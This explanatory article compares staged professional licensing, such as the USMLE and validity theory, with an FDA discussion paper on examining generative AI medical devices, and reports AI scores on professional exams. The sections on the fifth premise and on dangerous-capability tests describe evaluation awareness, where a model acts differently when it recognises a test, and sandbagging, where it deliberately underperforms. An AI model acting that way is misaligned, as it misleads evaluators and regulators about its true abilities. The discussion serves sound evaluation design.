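# Staged Examinations for Certifying AI Systems Before Deployment, and Whether Passing Shows Understanding

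## What passing an examination is supposed to show

A professional examination is a test that someone must pass before practising an occupation or using one of its titles. The Chinese civil service periodically tested its officials to decide whether they were fit to stay in their posts, and the European guilds of the 1200s to 1400s admitted people to a trade through apprenticeship and the judgement of existing members. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) trace this history in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* and cite 2015 estimates that the United States had more than 1,100 licensed occupations, covering roughly 30% of its workers. The usual justification is protection of the public, because patients and clients often cannot tell whether a practitioner is competent, and an incompetent one can do lasting harm.

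Researchers and regulators have proposed that AI systems should enter responsible work in a similar way, by passing a staged examination and then going through supervised work and re-examination. A staged examination is a series of tests of different kinds, each of which the candidate must pass before taking the next or gaining more freedom. The proposal depends on inferring competence from a pass. Examiners have long made that inference about human candidates, and a body of theory supports it, but both the practice and the theory rely on facts about people that examiners seldom need to mention.

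### The path to a medical licence

Medicine in the United States shows how the stages fit together. A future doctor goes through medical school, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and a period of supervised hospital work called residency, and then applies to a state medical board for a licence. Two organisations, the Federation of State Medical Boards and NBME, sponsor the examination. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) describes its three parts, called Steps:

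| Part | What it tests | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The basic sciences: mechanisms of health, disease and treatment | About 280 multiple-choice questions in one day |
| Step 2 Clinical Knowledge | The clinical science a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision | About 316 multiple-choice questions in one day |
| Step 3 | The knowledge a doctor needs to practise without supervision, above all in managing outpatients | About 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 simulated cases on a computer, over two days |

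Students can take Step 1 and Step 2 in either order, usually while still at medical school. Passing both does not allow them to treat patients unsupervised. Graduates then enter residency, a salaried post of three years or more in which senior doctors oversee their work. To take Step 3, they must have a medical degree and have passed Steps 1 and 2, and USMLE recommends that they first complete, or nearly complete, at least one year of residency. The state board considers the degree, training and examination results together before granting a licence.

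Candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly to pass. The exact share varies between Steps and between versions of the same Step, and there is no quota of passes or failures. Candidates who fail may retake a Step, but they may take it no more than three times in twelve months. A fourth attempt must come at least a year after the first and six months after the most recent. Candidates who have made four attempts at any one Step without passing may not take any Step again. Candidates may not repeat a Step they have passed, except to meet a licensing authority's time limit, and those who fail such a repeat of Step 1 or Step 2 become ineligible for Step 3.

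Until 2020 the sequence had another part, Step 2 Clinical Skills. Med School Watercooler's *USA COM faculty reacts to elimination of Step 2 clinical skills exam* (2021) describes a simulated doctor's office with several "standardized patients", actors trained to present the same complaint in the same way to every candidate. Only six sites in the country offered the test. *Evolution of Clinical Skills Assessment in the USMLE* (2021) recounts that the pandemic interrupted it in March 2020. The sponsors at first planned to spend 12 to 18 months improving it, but in January 2021 USMLE (2021) announced that they had dropped the work and had no plans to bring the test back. Candidates take every remaining part on a computer. Medical schools and the supervisors of residents now judge how future doctors examine and talk to patients.

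### Certificates, licences and kinds of examination

A certificate is a statement by an examiner that a named candidate met a stated standard at a stated time. A licence is legal permission to do certain work, and a certificate is usually one condition for it. The USMLE transcript of a doctor who has passed Step 3 is a certificate, but it does not give the doctor the right to practise.

Professional usage is somewhat narrower. Margolis and colleagues explain that "certification" traditionally means a voluntary credential for more advanced practice. For example, a licensed doctor who wants to be a board-certified plastic surgeon completes further training and passes a specialty board's examination. The distinction between certification and licensing is not always clear, since teachers in some places cannot work without certification, which makes it effectively a licence. Both credentials show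 that the holder has met a minimum standard. Licensing examinations are not designed to rank those who pass or to predict who will do best in a job. Similarly, a driving licence makes someone eligible to work as a delivery driver but does not show which applicant drives best.

Examinations also differ in whether they test knowledge, by asking questions about the work, or performance, by having the candidate do a piece of the work while an examiner watches or marks the result afterwards. Step 1 tests knowledge, the abandoned clinical skills test tested performance, and the simulated cases of Step 3 fall somewhere in between. Many American bar examinations include a similar intermediate task, in which candidates receive a small set of documents and have to produce what a practising lawyer would produce from it. The distinction matters because a candidate who picks the right treatment from a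 list may still fail to give it on a ward.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that shaped the modern theory, Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score rather than to the test itself, because the score also depends on who answers the questions and in what setting. He held that only evidence can settle whether that meaning holds for another population or setting. Decades of results from medical students therefore do not establish what the same score means when a different kind of candidate obtains it.

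Messick described two ways a conclusion drawn from a test can be wrong. The test may miss important parts of the ability it is meant to measure (the "construct"), a problem he called construct underrepresentation. Scores may also depend on something other than that ability. Poor readers, for example, lose marks on a science test with needlessly difficult wording. This second error can also raise a score, as when a musician in a sight-reading test happens to get a piece she has drilled for months. The examiner learns little from her good performance about how well she reads music at sight.

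The American Educational Research Association and two other bodies publish the professional standard, *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, which likewise ties validity to particular interpretations of scores for particular uses. Some theorists object that such definitions conflate what a score means with whether anyone should act on it.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats the decision as a separate part of the reasoning. Margolis and colleagues apply his approach to credentials, using a chain of four inferences to get from an answer sheet to a licence. Suppose a candidate answers 70% of the questions in Step 2 correctly.

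- Scoring: the 70% accurately records the performance, under standard conditions and without prior knowledge of the questions.
- Generalisation: the candidate would do about as well on the many other questions that the examiners could have drawn from the same field.
- Extrapolation: the result indicates how the candidate will perform with real patients.
- Use: the result justifies a decision, such as admission to the next stage.

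All four inferences have to hold, and strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. Margolis and colleagues compare the whole argument to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Testing organisations find the scoring and generalisation inferences much easier to support than the extrapolation inference, because they control the questions and the marking but not what happens in the hospital.

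### How a language model is trained and tested

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is to follow a given text, and writes by adding one fragment at a time. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights to make the program better at predicting the next fragment across an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. They then train it on narrower material: example answers written by people, ratings of its own replies, and tasks with checkable solutions, where each success makes similar attempts more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Users rarely deal with the weights alone, because the developer, or the company that deploys the product, adds written instructions, settings such as how long the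 program may work on a problem, and tools such as a search engine. An examination of AI therefore tests the model together with its settings, tools and instructions.

Most tests of language models use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A program sends the questions to the model, marks the replies and reports the share that are correct. The software that manages the model's memory, tools and number of attempts during the test is called the harness, and the same model can score differently under different harnesses. Models also usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same question may produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Many benchmarks are public, including their answers, while the makers of others keep back a held-out set of questions that neither developers nor models see before the test. Unless someone imposes a limit,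 a developer can repeat a public test as often as it likes while it adjusts the model, whereas a medical student has four attempts.

### The argument from a pass to deployment

The case for deploying a system because it passed an examination needs six premises. Kane's chain contains most of them in some form, but several are left unstated when the candidates are human because they seem obvious.

1. *The questions and the pass mark fairly sample the work.* No examination covers a whole profession. The three Steps put about a thousand multiple-choice questions to each candidate, and the outline of possible topics is longer than any one of them can cover. Doctors accept the gaps because experienced practitioners write the questions and because much of what they leave out is second nature to anyone who has finished medical school. A model has not been to medical school, and its abilities need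 not come in the combinations familiar from people. It might answer a specialist's question and fail at something that no examiner thought worth asking. A pass mark (the lowest score that counts as a pass) that experts chose with medical graduates in mind may also leave room for mistakes that no graduate would make.

2. *The candidate had not seen the questions.* USMLE goes to some trouble to secure this. It treats its questions as confidential property and forbids candidates even to reconstruct them from memory, and test centre staff have candidates turn out their pockets and take off their glasses for inspection. From 2028 the three Steps will take place on only 45 days a year in total, a change that, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE to Limit Testing Dates Starting in 2028* (2026), is partly a security measure. Leaks happen anyway, but a human cheat has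 to find the questions and remember them. A model's training text may contain questions, answers or close copies without anyone's having put them there on purpose, and a model with a search tool may find them during the test. Both are forms of contamination.

3. *The candidate prepared for the work and not only for the examination.* Medical students cram, of course. USMLE itself offers more than 100 free sample questions for each Step, and Margolis and colleagues worry about courses that teach tactics for passing in place of the subject. Still, the cramming comes on top of years of lectures and hospital placements, which the rules require whatever the score. No such rule binds the developer of a model. A high score attracts customers, so a developer has a reason to train the model on thousands of exercises in the style of one examination, and the score alone does not reveal what else the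 training included.

4. *The right answers come from something that would also answer the questions not asked.* Nobody can memorise a separate answer to everything a doctor might face. When a person does well on a broad set of unfamiliar questions, examiners reasonably conclude that she has grasped how the subject hangs together and could have answered many others. That conclusion leans on the limits of human memory, which a model does not share. It may arrive at the correct option because certain words in the question usually appear near that option in print. The result would be a rehearsed answer, one that depends on features of the practised question and fails when these change. A mark of "correct" looks the same in either case.

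5. *The system deployed is, and behaves as, the system examined.* For a doctor, a passport is almost enough. The name on it has to match the candidate's permit, candidates show identification again after each break, and the person who passed is the person who later sees patients. An AI product can keep its name while the developer retrains the model or a hospital rewrites the instructions and connects new tools. Behaviour may differ even if nobody has changed anything. People also take more care when an examiner is watching, but a written paper mainly measures what they know, and they cannot fake knowledge for a day. A model might recognise from the form of a question that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and respond otherwise than it would in ordinary use.

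6. *Success under examination conditions carries over to practice.* Good care depends on communication, on teamwork and on whether patients follow advice, as well as on what the doctor knows. Medical licensing does not rest this premise on the written papers alone. Residency is a form of supervised practice, in which the candidate does real work while a qualified person checks it, and studies of practising doctors have linked higher examination scores to better care. Those studies are about doctors, and a model that passes has no residency behind it unless someone arranges one. The questions it has answered will usually have arrived complete, with the relevant findings already picked out and typed. In a clinic someone first has to notice those findings and enter them, and then decide what to do with the reply.

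## Staged examinations proposed for AI systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the country, has outlined the most developed plan so far for examining AI in stages. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or sound. Software with a medical purpose can count as a device, so a chatbot that advises patients may need the FDA's permission, as a pacemaker does.

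Under the plan, a manufacturer would test its product first on standard tasks and then in clinical or near-clinical conditions, and testing would continue after the product went on sale. The FDA calls this competency assessment and says the training and evaluation of physicians inspired it "at a high level". In *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring compares the first stage to board examinations and the second to supervised practice.

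The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in how it regulates, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approach. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency wants responses to the paper to inform future guidance.

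There are also few precedents. According to MedTech Dive, no device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a near exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc follows a fixed protocol and uses a language model to hold the conversation.

### From licensing doctors to examining software

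Manufacturers traditionally test medical software by running it on a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. That works for a program that takes a heart trace and reports whether the rhythm is normal. A chat program accepts anything a patient types and may answer the same question differently each time. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's view that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs for the traditional method. Examiners in medicine cannot present candidates with every possible patient either, so they have long relied on a sample.

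Several academics had already drawn the parallel. Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing for medical AI in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. Innolitics reports that the FDA cites Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026). Eglovitch quotes the FDA as saying that two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation. The path proposed in those studies is modelled on medical training, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

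The FDA has borrowed the staged sequence of medical licensing, but it authorises a product for the use its manufacturer intends, whereas a state board licenses a person for a broad field of practice. A chat program authorised to advise on skin complaints would not be allowed to advise on chest pain, however well it might do so. Passing the FDA's version therefore has to support a narrower conclusion than passing a doctor's examinations does, which should make the conclusion easier to defend.

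### The risk grid

The amount of evidence a manufacturer needs would depend on risk, which the FDA plots on two axes. The horizontal axis tracks what the software does and how independently, and Crowell & Moring describe four positions along it. At the first, the software gives information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack, without pointing to an action. At the second, the information directs an action, for example through strongly worded advice to seek emergency care. At the third, the software acts under a health professional's supervision, perhaps by prescribing a drug, and at the fourth it acts without supervision. The vertical axis shows how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

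Because the axes are separate, a product can act independently without falling in the riskiest corner of the grid. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A program that only gives advice can still rank high. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics relays them, advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high.

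People with chest pain might consult a chat program at home. The FDA would not consider the program's replies any less directive if they included "talk to your doctor." The agency is considering whether patients need extra protection because they may be unable to judge how reliable an answer is, and it raises a similar question about generalists who use software meant for specialists. It would also look at whole conversations, since a chat may begin with general information and end by telling someone what to do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is concerned both that the program might lead a patient with a heart attack to stay home and that it might send many healthy people to hospital.

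Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to an international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The grid replaces probability with independence, on the reasoning that a mistake is more likely to reach a patient when nobody is checking. The substitution is imperfect because independence affects how many errors get through, but not how many the software makes. An autonomous program that makes few errors could do less harm than an advisory one that makes many, so the examination is needed to find the error rate.

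The FDA has not yet said what evidence each part of the grid would require. Covington notes that the grid also does not settle which functions count as devices, or how it relates to the three existing device risk classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design products to fall just inside an easier category.

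### The first stage: benchmarking

The first stage would test the product outside the clinic on large numbers of set tasks. The law firm WSGR describes three areas that apply to generative AI devices generally (safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability) and a fourth for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, breaks these down into the paper's ten elements:

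| Area | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device spots an emergency as a case develops, whether it reassures people wrongly, and whether it sends too few or too many for urgent care |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Resistance to manipulation, hidden instructions and gradual drift during a conversation; needless refusals also count as failures |
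| Safety | Judging its own uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information, and whether the device defers to a clinician when it should |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and performance of the task | Current guidelines, unsafe drug combinations, treatments to avoid, and patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, the range of diagnoses considered, and settling on one too early |
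| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, conversion of units, and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suitability for the reader, empathy, coercive language, and users' tendency to trust a machine too readily |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Consistency over repeated runs, rewordings, changes in the order of information, and long conversations |
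| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic systems | Agentic competence | Planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and pausing for human approval before an irreversible step |

Some of these elements would look odd in an examination for people. No medical board asks a student the same question ten times in different words, because it assumes that someone who knows the answer will still know it when the wording changes. The FDA's robustness element tests that assumption. It therefore bears on the fourth premise, that whatever produces the correct answers would also answer questions that were not asked. It can expose a rehearsed answer if the changes go beyond the variations the model was trained on.

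The FDA does not expect to apply every element to every device. A program that only summarises scans, for example, might have no conversations to assess. Whichever elements apply, the examination would cover the finished product as people will use it. A good result for the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a product runs, would probably not be enough, because instructions, search tools, safety filters and screen design can change how the product performs. Testing the finished product addresses half of the fifth premise, because it makes the examined system the same as the deployed one on the day of the test.

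It is harder to decide who should see the questions. WSGR explains that the FDA uses the term "benchmarking" for published, reusable tests, though it might also accept tests that a manufacturer writes for its own device. Shared tests would let reviewers compare products. But the FDA recognises that public tests suffer from contamination, from saturation (scores so high that the test no longer separates good systems from better ones) and from questions that poorly represent real patients. It asks whether outside organisations could keep some test data hidden. The USMLE publishes its topics but keeps its questions secret. A fully public benchmark lacks that secrecy, on which the second premise depends.

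The FDA would want manufacturers to set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Lenz notes that these criteria normally follow from a product's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose output varies. Lenz argues that the FDA should have addressed this question before discussing risk and testing.

### The second stage: clinical confirmation

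A product that does well on set tasks may still disappoint in a clinic, and the FDA is considering a second stage for that reason. It lists five approaches, which Innolitics puts in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the manufacturer runs the device on records or other inputs from real patients, adding artificial cases where data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment: the device runs in a working clinic and records its outputs, but nobody treating the patients sees them.
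3. Standardised patient interactions: trained actors play patients and converse with the device.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from the device.
5. A prospective study: researchers follow patients from the start, in some cases as a randomised trial.

The third approach is close to the clinical skills test that the USMLE discontinued in 2021. Software may be easier to examine this way than students were, since an actor can talk to a chat program without anyone travelling to a test centre.

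Manufacturers would not have to use all five approaches, and many might never need a trial. For the chest-pain program, retrospective evaluation would show whether its advice suited the patients whose records it read. It would show little about whether people describe their symptoms well enough to get that advice, or whether they follow it. Shadow deployment also can't show whether people follow the advice, because the replies are hidden and nobody acts on them. A manufacturer that stops at the early approaches has tested the software in a clinical setting, but has not tested what happens when someone relies on it. The sixth premise, transfer to practice, then depends on a further inference.

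Lenz considers all five reasonable and notes that manufacturers of other devices have used such methods before. In her view, the two stages amount to what engineers call verification and validation, and it is not yet clear whether new names will help. The difficult statistical problem is choosing the size of a study. The FDA concedes that some of these designs would not measure the usual treatment outcomes, and it asks how manufacturers should then make that choice.

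### Compared with whom, and in whose judgement

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so examiners need something to compare the device with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the accepted standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's test, which is whether the device does at least as well as a reference clinician on the same task. Whether the reference should be a generalist or a specialist is undecided.

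The choice between the median clinician and a panel's majority vote as the benchmark can determine whether a device passes. Suppose five clinicians each judge 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. A device that scored 85% would beat the median clinician by five percentage points but fall about nine short of the panel. Real clinicians share training and blind spots, so the panel's advantage would usually be smaller, but a manufacturer would still have good reason to prefer the median.

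Even requiring an AI system to match the median clinician is stricter than the minimum standard for doctors, since about half of practising clinicians perform below the median. But a weakness in widely used software recurs wherever the software runs, so it can affect more patients than a single doctor's weakness.

WSGR describes two further possibilities. Examiners might measure how well the device and a clinician perform together, if a clinician will use it. They might also compare the device with the care that patients would otherwise receive, which could mean a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, leans towards the second. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* describes a "better than today" standard in the agency's plan of 13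 November 2026. Such a standard could allow a mediocre device in a district without doctors, but the same exam result would not justify using it in a well-staffed hospital.

The FDA would want the people who mark the answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. They would use marking schemes based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect the same independence from a language model that did the marking. Innolitics sees this as an opening for automated marking and recommends checking a sample of the model's marks against those of human experts. The firm has advocated the method since 2024 and sells related services. Two models from different companies may still have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

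### Re-examination after launch

The FDA is considering three ways to keep checking a device once it is on sale. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after significant changes, such as changes to the underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations or reports. Or the manufacturer could watch for signs of declining performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or parts of the software. The FDA also asks whether other AI programs could do some of the monitoring and, if so, who would check those programs.

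More controversially, the agency asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before launch. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A study before launch tests one version of the product in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that no one predicted. However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected a patient. Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade for other devices, but says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

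The tradeoff would be easier to defend for poison ivy than for chest pain, where a single false reassurance can kill someone. A poor recommendation about a rash usually does little harm, and reviewers could correct it before many people had suffered.

### Who would examine, pay and revoke

For doctors, the USMLE's sponsors run the exam, the candidate pays for it, and a state board can revoke the licence. Under the FDA's plan, manufacturers would gather most of the evidence and the FDA would judge it. WSGR reports that the agency also asks whether qualified third parties could hold secret test data, run parts of the assessment or supply expert graders.

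The manufacturer would probably bear most of the cost, as it does now. Innolitics complains that companies must fund studies before they earn any revenue and that the expense can bankrupt them. Outside examiners would add to the cost, and would have a conflict of interest if manufacturers could choose among them. Medical students also pay for their examination, but they cannot choose a more lenient examiner. Commercial certification, which may reassure customers but is not a licence, raises the same concern. One example is the British standards body BSI's assessment of language-model applications, which dates from October 2026.

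Examiners would also need information that the manufacturer may not have, because many products run on a model from another company. The FDA proposes a voluntary file in which the developer of that model could confidentially describe its training data, known failures in health care and plans for updates. Knowing the training data would help an examiner judge the third premise, honest preparation. However, the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

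Under existing law the FDA can withdraw its approval of a high-risk device or order a recall. Either step would have wider effects than striking off a doctor, because a hospital that has built its night service around a chat program would lose the whole service at once. That may make a regulator slower to act. The FDA is still asking how to divide responsibility for monitoring between manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional bodies.

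### State power and the word "competency"

American states license doctors, while the federal government regulates devices. AI that diagnoses and prescribes fits both categories. A state may want to decide for itself, as Utah has done with its prescription pilot, and a manufacturer may not want to take a separate examination in each of the fifty states. National Law Review reports that CMS wants one national standard in place of state-by-state rules. CMS has a non-binding plan to work with the FDA on a faster route to approval, centred on a "novel competency-based approach". This route may override state requirements that differ from the FDA's.

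Congress may settle some of this. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would create a uniform federal approach and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. A national rule would spare manufacturers repeated testing, but states would lose the chance to catch problems that the national examiner missed.

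The FDA received more than 500 comments by its deadline of 19 October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) has separately called for oversight in proportion to risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the notion of competency, arguing that the word implies human-like or general ability. It wants the FDA to assess particular tasks under defined conditions and report where a device is and is not reliable. The tasks it suggests include gathering information, forming an assessment and recognising when a case needs escalation. Nearly all of them match elements on the FDA's list, and the FDA also ties its assessment to the device's intended use.

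The two sides therefore disagree more about what a pass shows than about what to test. When a doctor passes, examiners credit her with abilities they never tested, because of what they know about people. The Chamber would not give a device that credit. That is the safer reading of a pass until someone shows that a device with the tested abilities also has the others. The drawback is that users will give a product that accepts open-ended questions tasks that aren't on the list, and a manufacturer that disclaims general ability needs some other reason to trust the product with those tasks.

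### Tests for dangerous capability

Governments and AI developers also test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an unskilled person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Unlike in the examinations described so far, where a high score benefits the candidate, a high score here leads to restrictions, such as tighter security, limits on who may use the model or a delay in its release. The White House testing plan of August 2026 and New York's testing programme of November 2026 are of this kind.

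The same question can appear in a test of competence and in a test of dangerous capabilities. Pharmacists should know which combinations of common drugs are lethal, so a model that identifies them correctly shows competence in a pharmacy examination, but the same answer counts against its release in a test of whether it could help a poisoner.

A developer's incentive depends on whether a high score leads to permission or to restrictions. A developer that wants permission to deploy a medical product gains from an inflated score, so the examiner has to guard against leaked questions and narrow coaching. But if a high score would trigger restrictions, the developer gains from a score that understates the model's ability. The developer could get one by giving the model poor tools or few attempts, or by training it to refuse the questions without removing the knowledge behind them. The model might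 also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

The examiner's precautions therefore differ between competence examinations and danger tests. A competence examination should use the product exactly as patients will receive it, because extra help would inflate the result. In a danger test, testers should give the model the best tools and instructions they can find, and switch off its safety filters where possible, because a determined criminal would try to do the same. Contamination can let an incompetent AI assistant for doctors pass a competence examination, but in a danger test it is more likely to cause a false alarm. The FDA would mark a medical device down for declining a reasonable request, but a tester in a danger test would have to find out whether a model that refused could have answered.

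## Pass marks, stages and the chance of a false pass

The first premise of the argument for deployment is that the questions and the pass mark fairly represent the work. Language models now reach the usual pass marks on most of the multiple-choice professional examinations that researchers have given them. The value of those passes depends on where the pass marks came from and how easily a candidate below the standard could still reach them.

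### What AI systems have scored

In the most recent medical results, from September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on 1,273 public questions drawn from the USMLE. Every model scored above 60%, the usual human pass mark. Scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for the highest. The same models scored 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points lower on MedBullets, a newer collection of about 300 cases for students preparing for Steps 2 and 3, so a score depends partly on whose questions the examiner picks. Neither collection is a real sitting of the USMLE, which also includes simulated cases, and some models may have met these public questions in training.

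In finance, the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about longer cases, and Level III has cases with both multiple-choice and written answers. Candidates also need a degree and three years of professional experience. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reports that six models from that year passed every level of mock examinations with 980 questions. They were Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The best scores were 97.6% on Level I (Gemini 3.0 Pro) and 94.3% on Level II (GPT-5). An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, failed both of these levels.

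Level III separates the models more. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models a mock Level III paper in July 2025. The leading models scored similarly on the multiple-choice questions, mostly between 71% and 75%, but differed widely on the written answers. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) came first with 79.1% overall.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals awards certificates in privacy and AI governance. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) tested ten models on sample exams for four of these certificates in August 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all four, with average scores of 91.3% and 92.1%.

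Several of these passes rest on guesses about the pass mark. The CFA Institute keeps its mark secret and, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), may vary it slightly with the question set. Patel and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier studies, and Shetty and colleagues give the estimated mark for Level III as 63% in one place and 65% in another. The privacy association converts raw marks to a secret scale on which 300 out of 500 is a pass. Witherspoon and colleagues estimate that this means answering between 66% and 83% of the questions correctly. The leading models would pass at any plausible mark, but an outsider cannot tell whether Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, passed the AI governance exam with its score of 72.7%.

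Instructions can also decide whether a model passes. Patel and colleagues used a pass mark of 60% for the Level II questions. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 55.7% when they asked for only the answers, and 69.9% when they told it to reason step by step first.

The best-known result of this kind came in March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to admit lawyers. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in 2024 and found that the figure came from February sittings, where many candidates are retaking the examination after failing in July and tend to score lower. He put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a July sitting, at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th among those who had passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues,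 2025) similarly says that later re-evaluations placed GPT-4 between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

GPT-4's answers were the same in each of these comparisons, and only the comparison group changed. A bar examination has a fixed pass mark, so the percentile did not affect whether GPT-4 passed, though it did affect how people interpreted the pass. Martínez also found problems in how OpenAI arrived at the essay marks, which makes the pass less certain than the multiple-choice score.

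### Two examinations that models failed

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take a 50-question knowledge test, write a judgment on a set of facts within two hours, and attend an interview. Karp and colleagues tested three 2025 models on the first two parts: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. They connected each model to a search system containing statutes, commentary and past rulings, and tuned the setup on five earlier exam papers. On the earlier knowledge tests, GPT-4.1 scored 88.4%, Claude 85.1% and Bielik 77.4%.

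The team then tested the models on the 2025 examination, with one submission per model, under the time limits for human candidates and without having seen the questions. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the knowledge test and Bielik 70%. Claude's provider limits how many requests a user can send, and the search system needed many requests for each question, so Claude answered only 30 of the 50 questions in the hour. It got 20 right, for a score of 40%.

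Bad luck is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's drop. A system that could answer 88.4% of such questions would score 37 or fewer out of 50 less than once in 200 papers. The examiners told the team that the new questions differed in difficulty from the old ones. The researchers also picked their search system because it did best on the old papers. When they later ran the 2025 questions through a simpler system, GPT-4.1 scored 84%, so the preliminary results had led them to choose the worse system.

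The models did much worse on the written judgment. To pass, candidates needed 50 marks out of 100 and no fundamental legal errors. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 marks, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and none of the three earned any marks for its use of legal provisions. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, and Claude cited articles of law that do not exist. GPT-4.1's text looked professionally drafted at first glance, but its reasoning addressed a problem that the case did not contain. Karp and colleagues cite a similar result from the Brazilian bar examination, where models passed the multiple-choice part but wrote petitions that specialists judged incomplete or procedurally deficient.

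The European Qualifying Examination is for future patent attorneys who want to represent clients before the European Patent Office. Its preliminary paper asks candidates to judge statements true or false, in groups of four about the same situation. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) tested models released between late 2023 and early 2025 on the legal questions from the 2012 to 2024 papers. The best model, a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, judged 82% of the statements correctly. No model reached the 90% that Khera and colleagues treat as the professional standard. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, scored between 50% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

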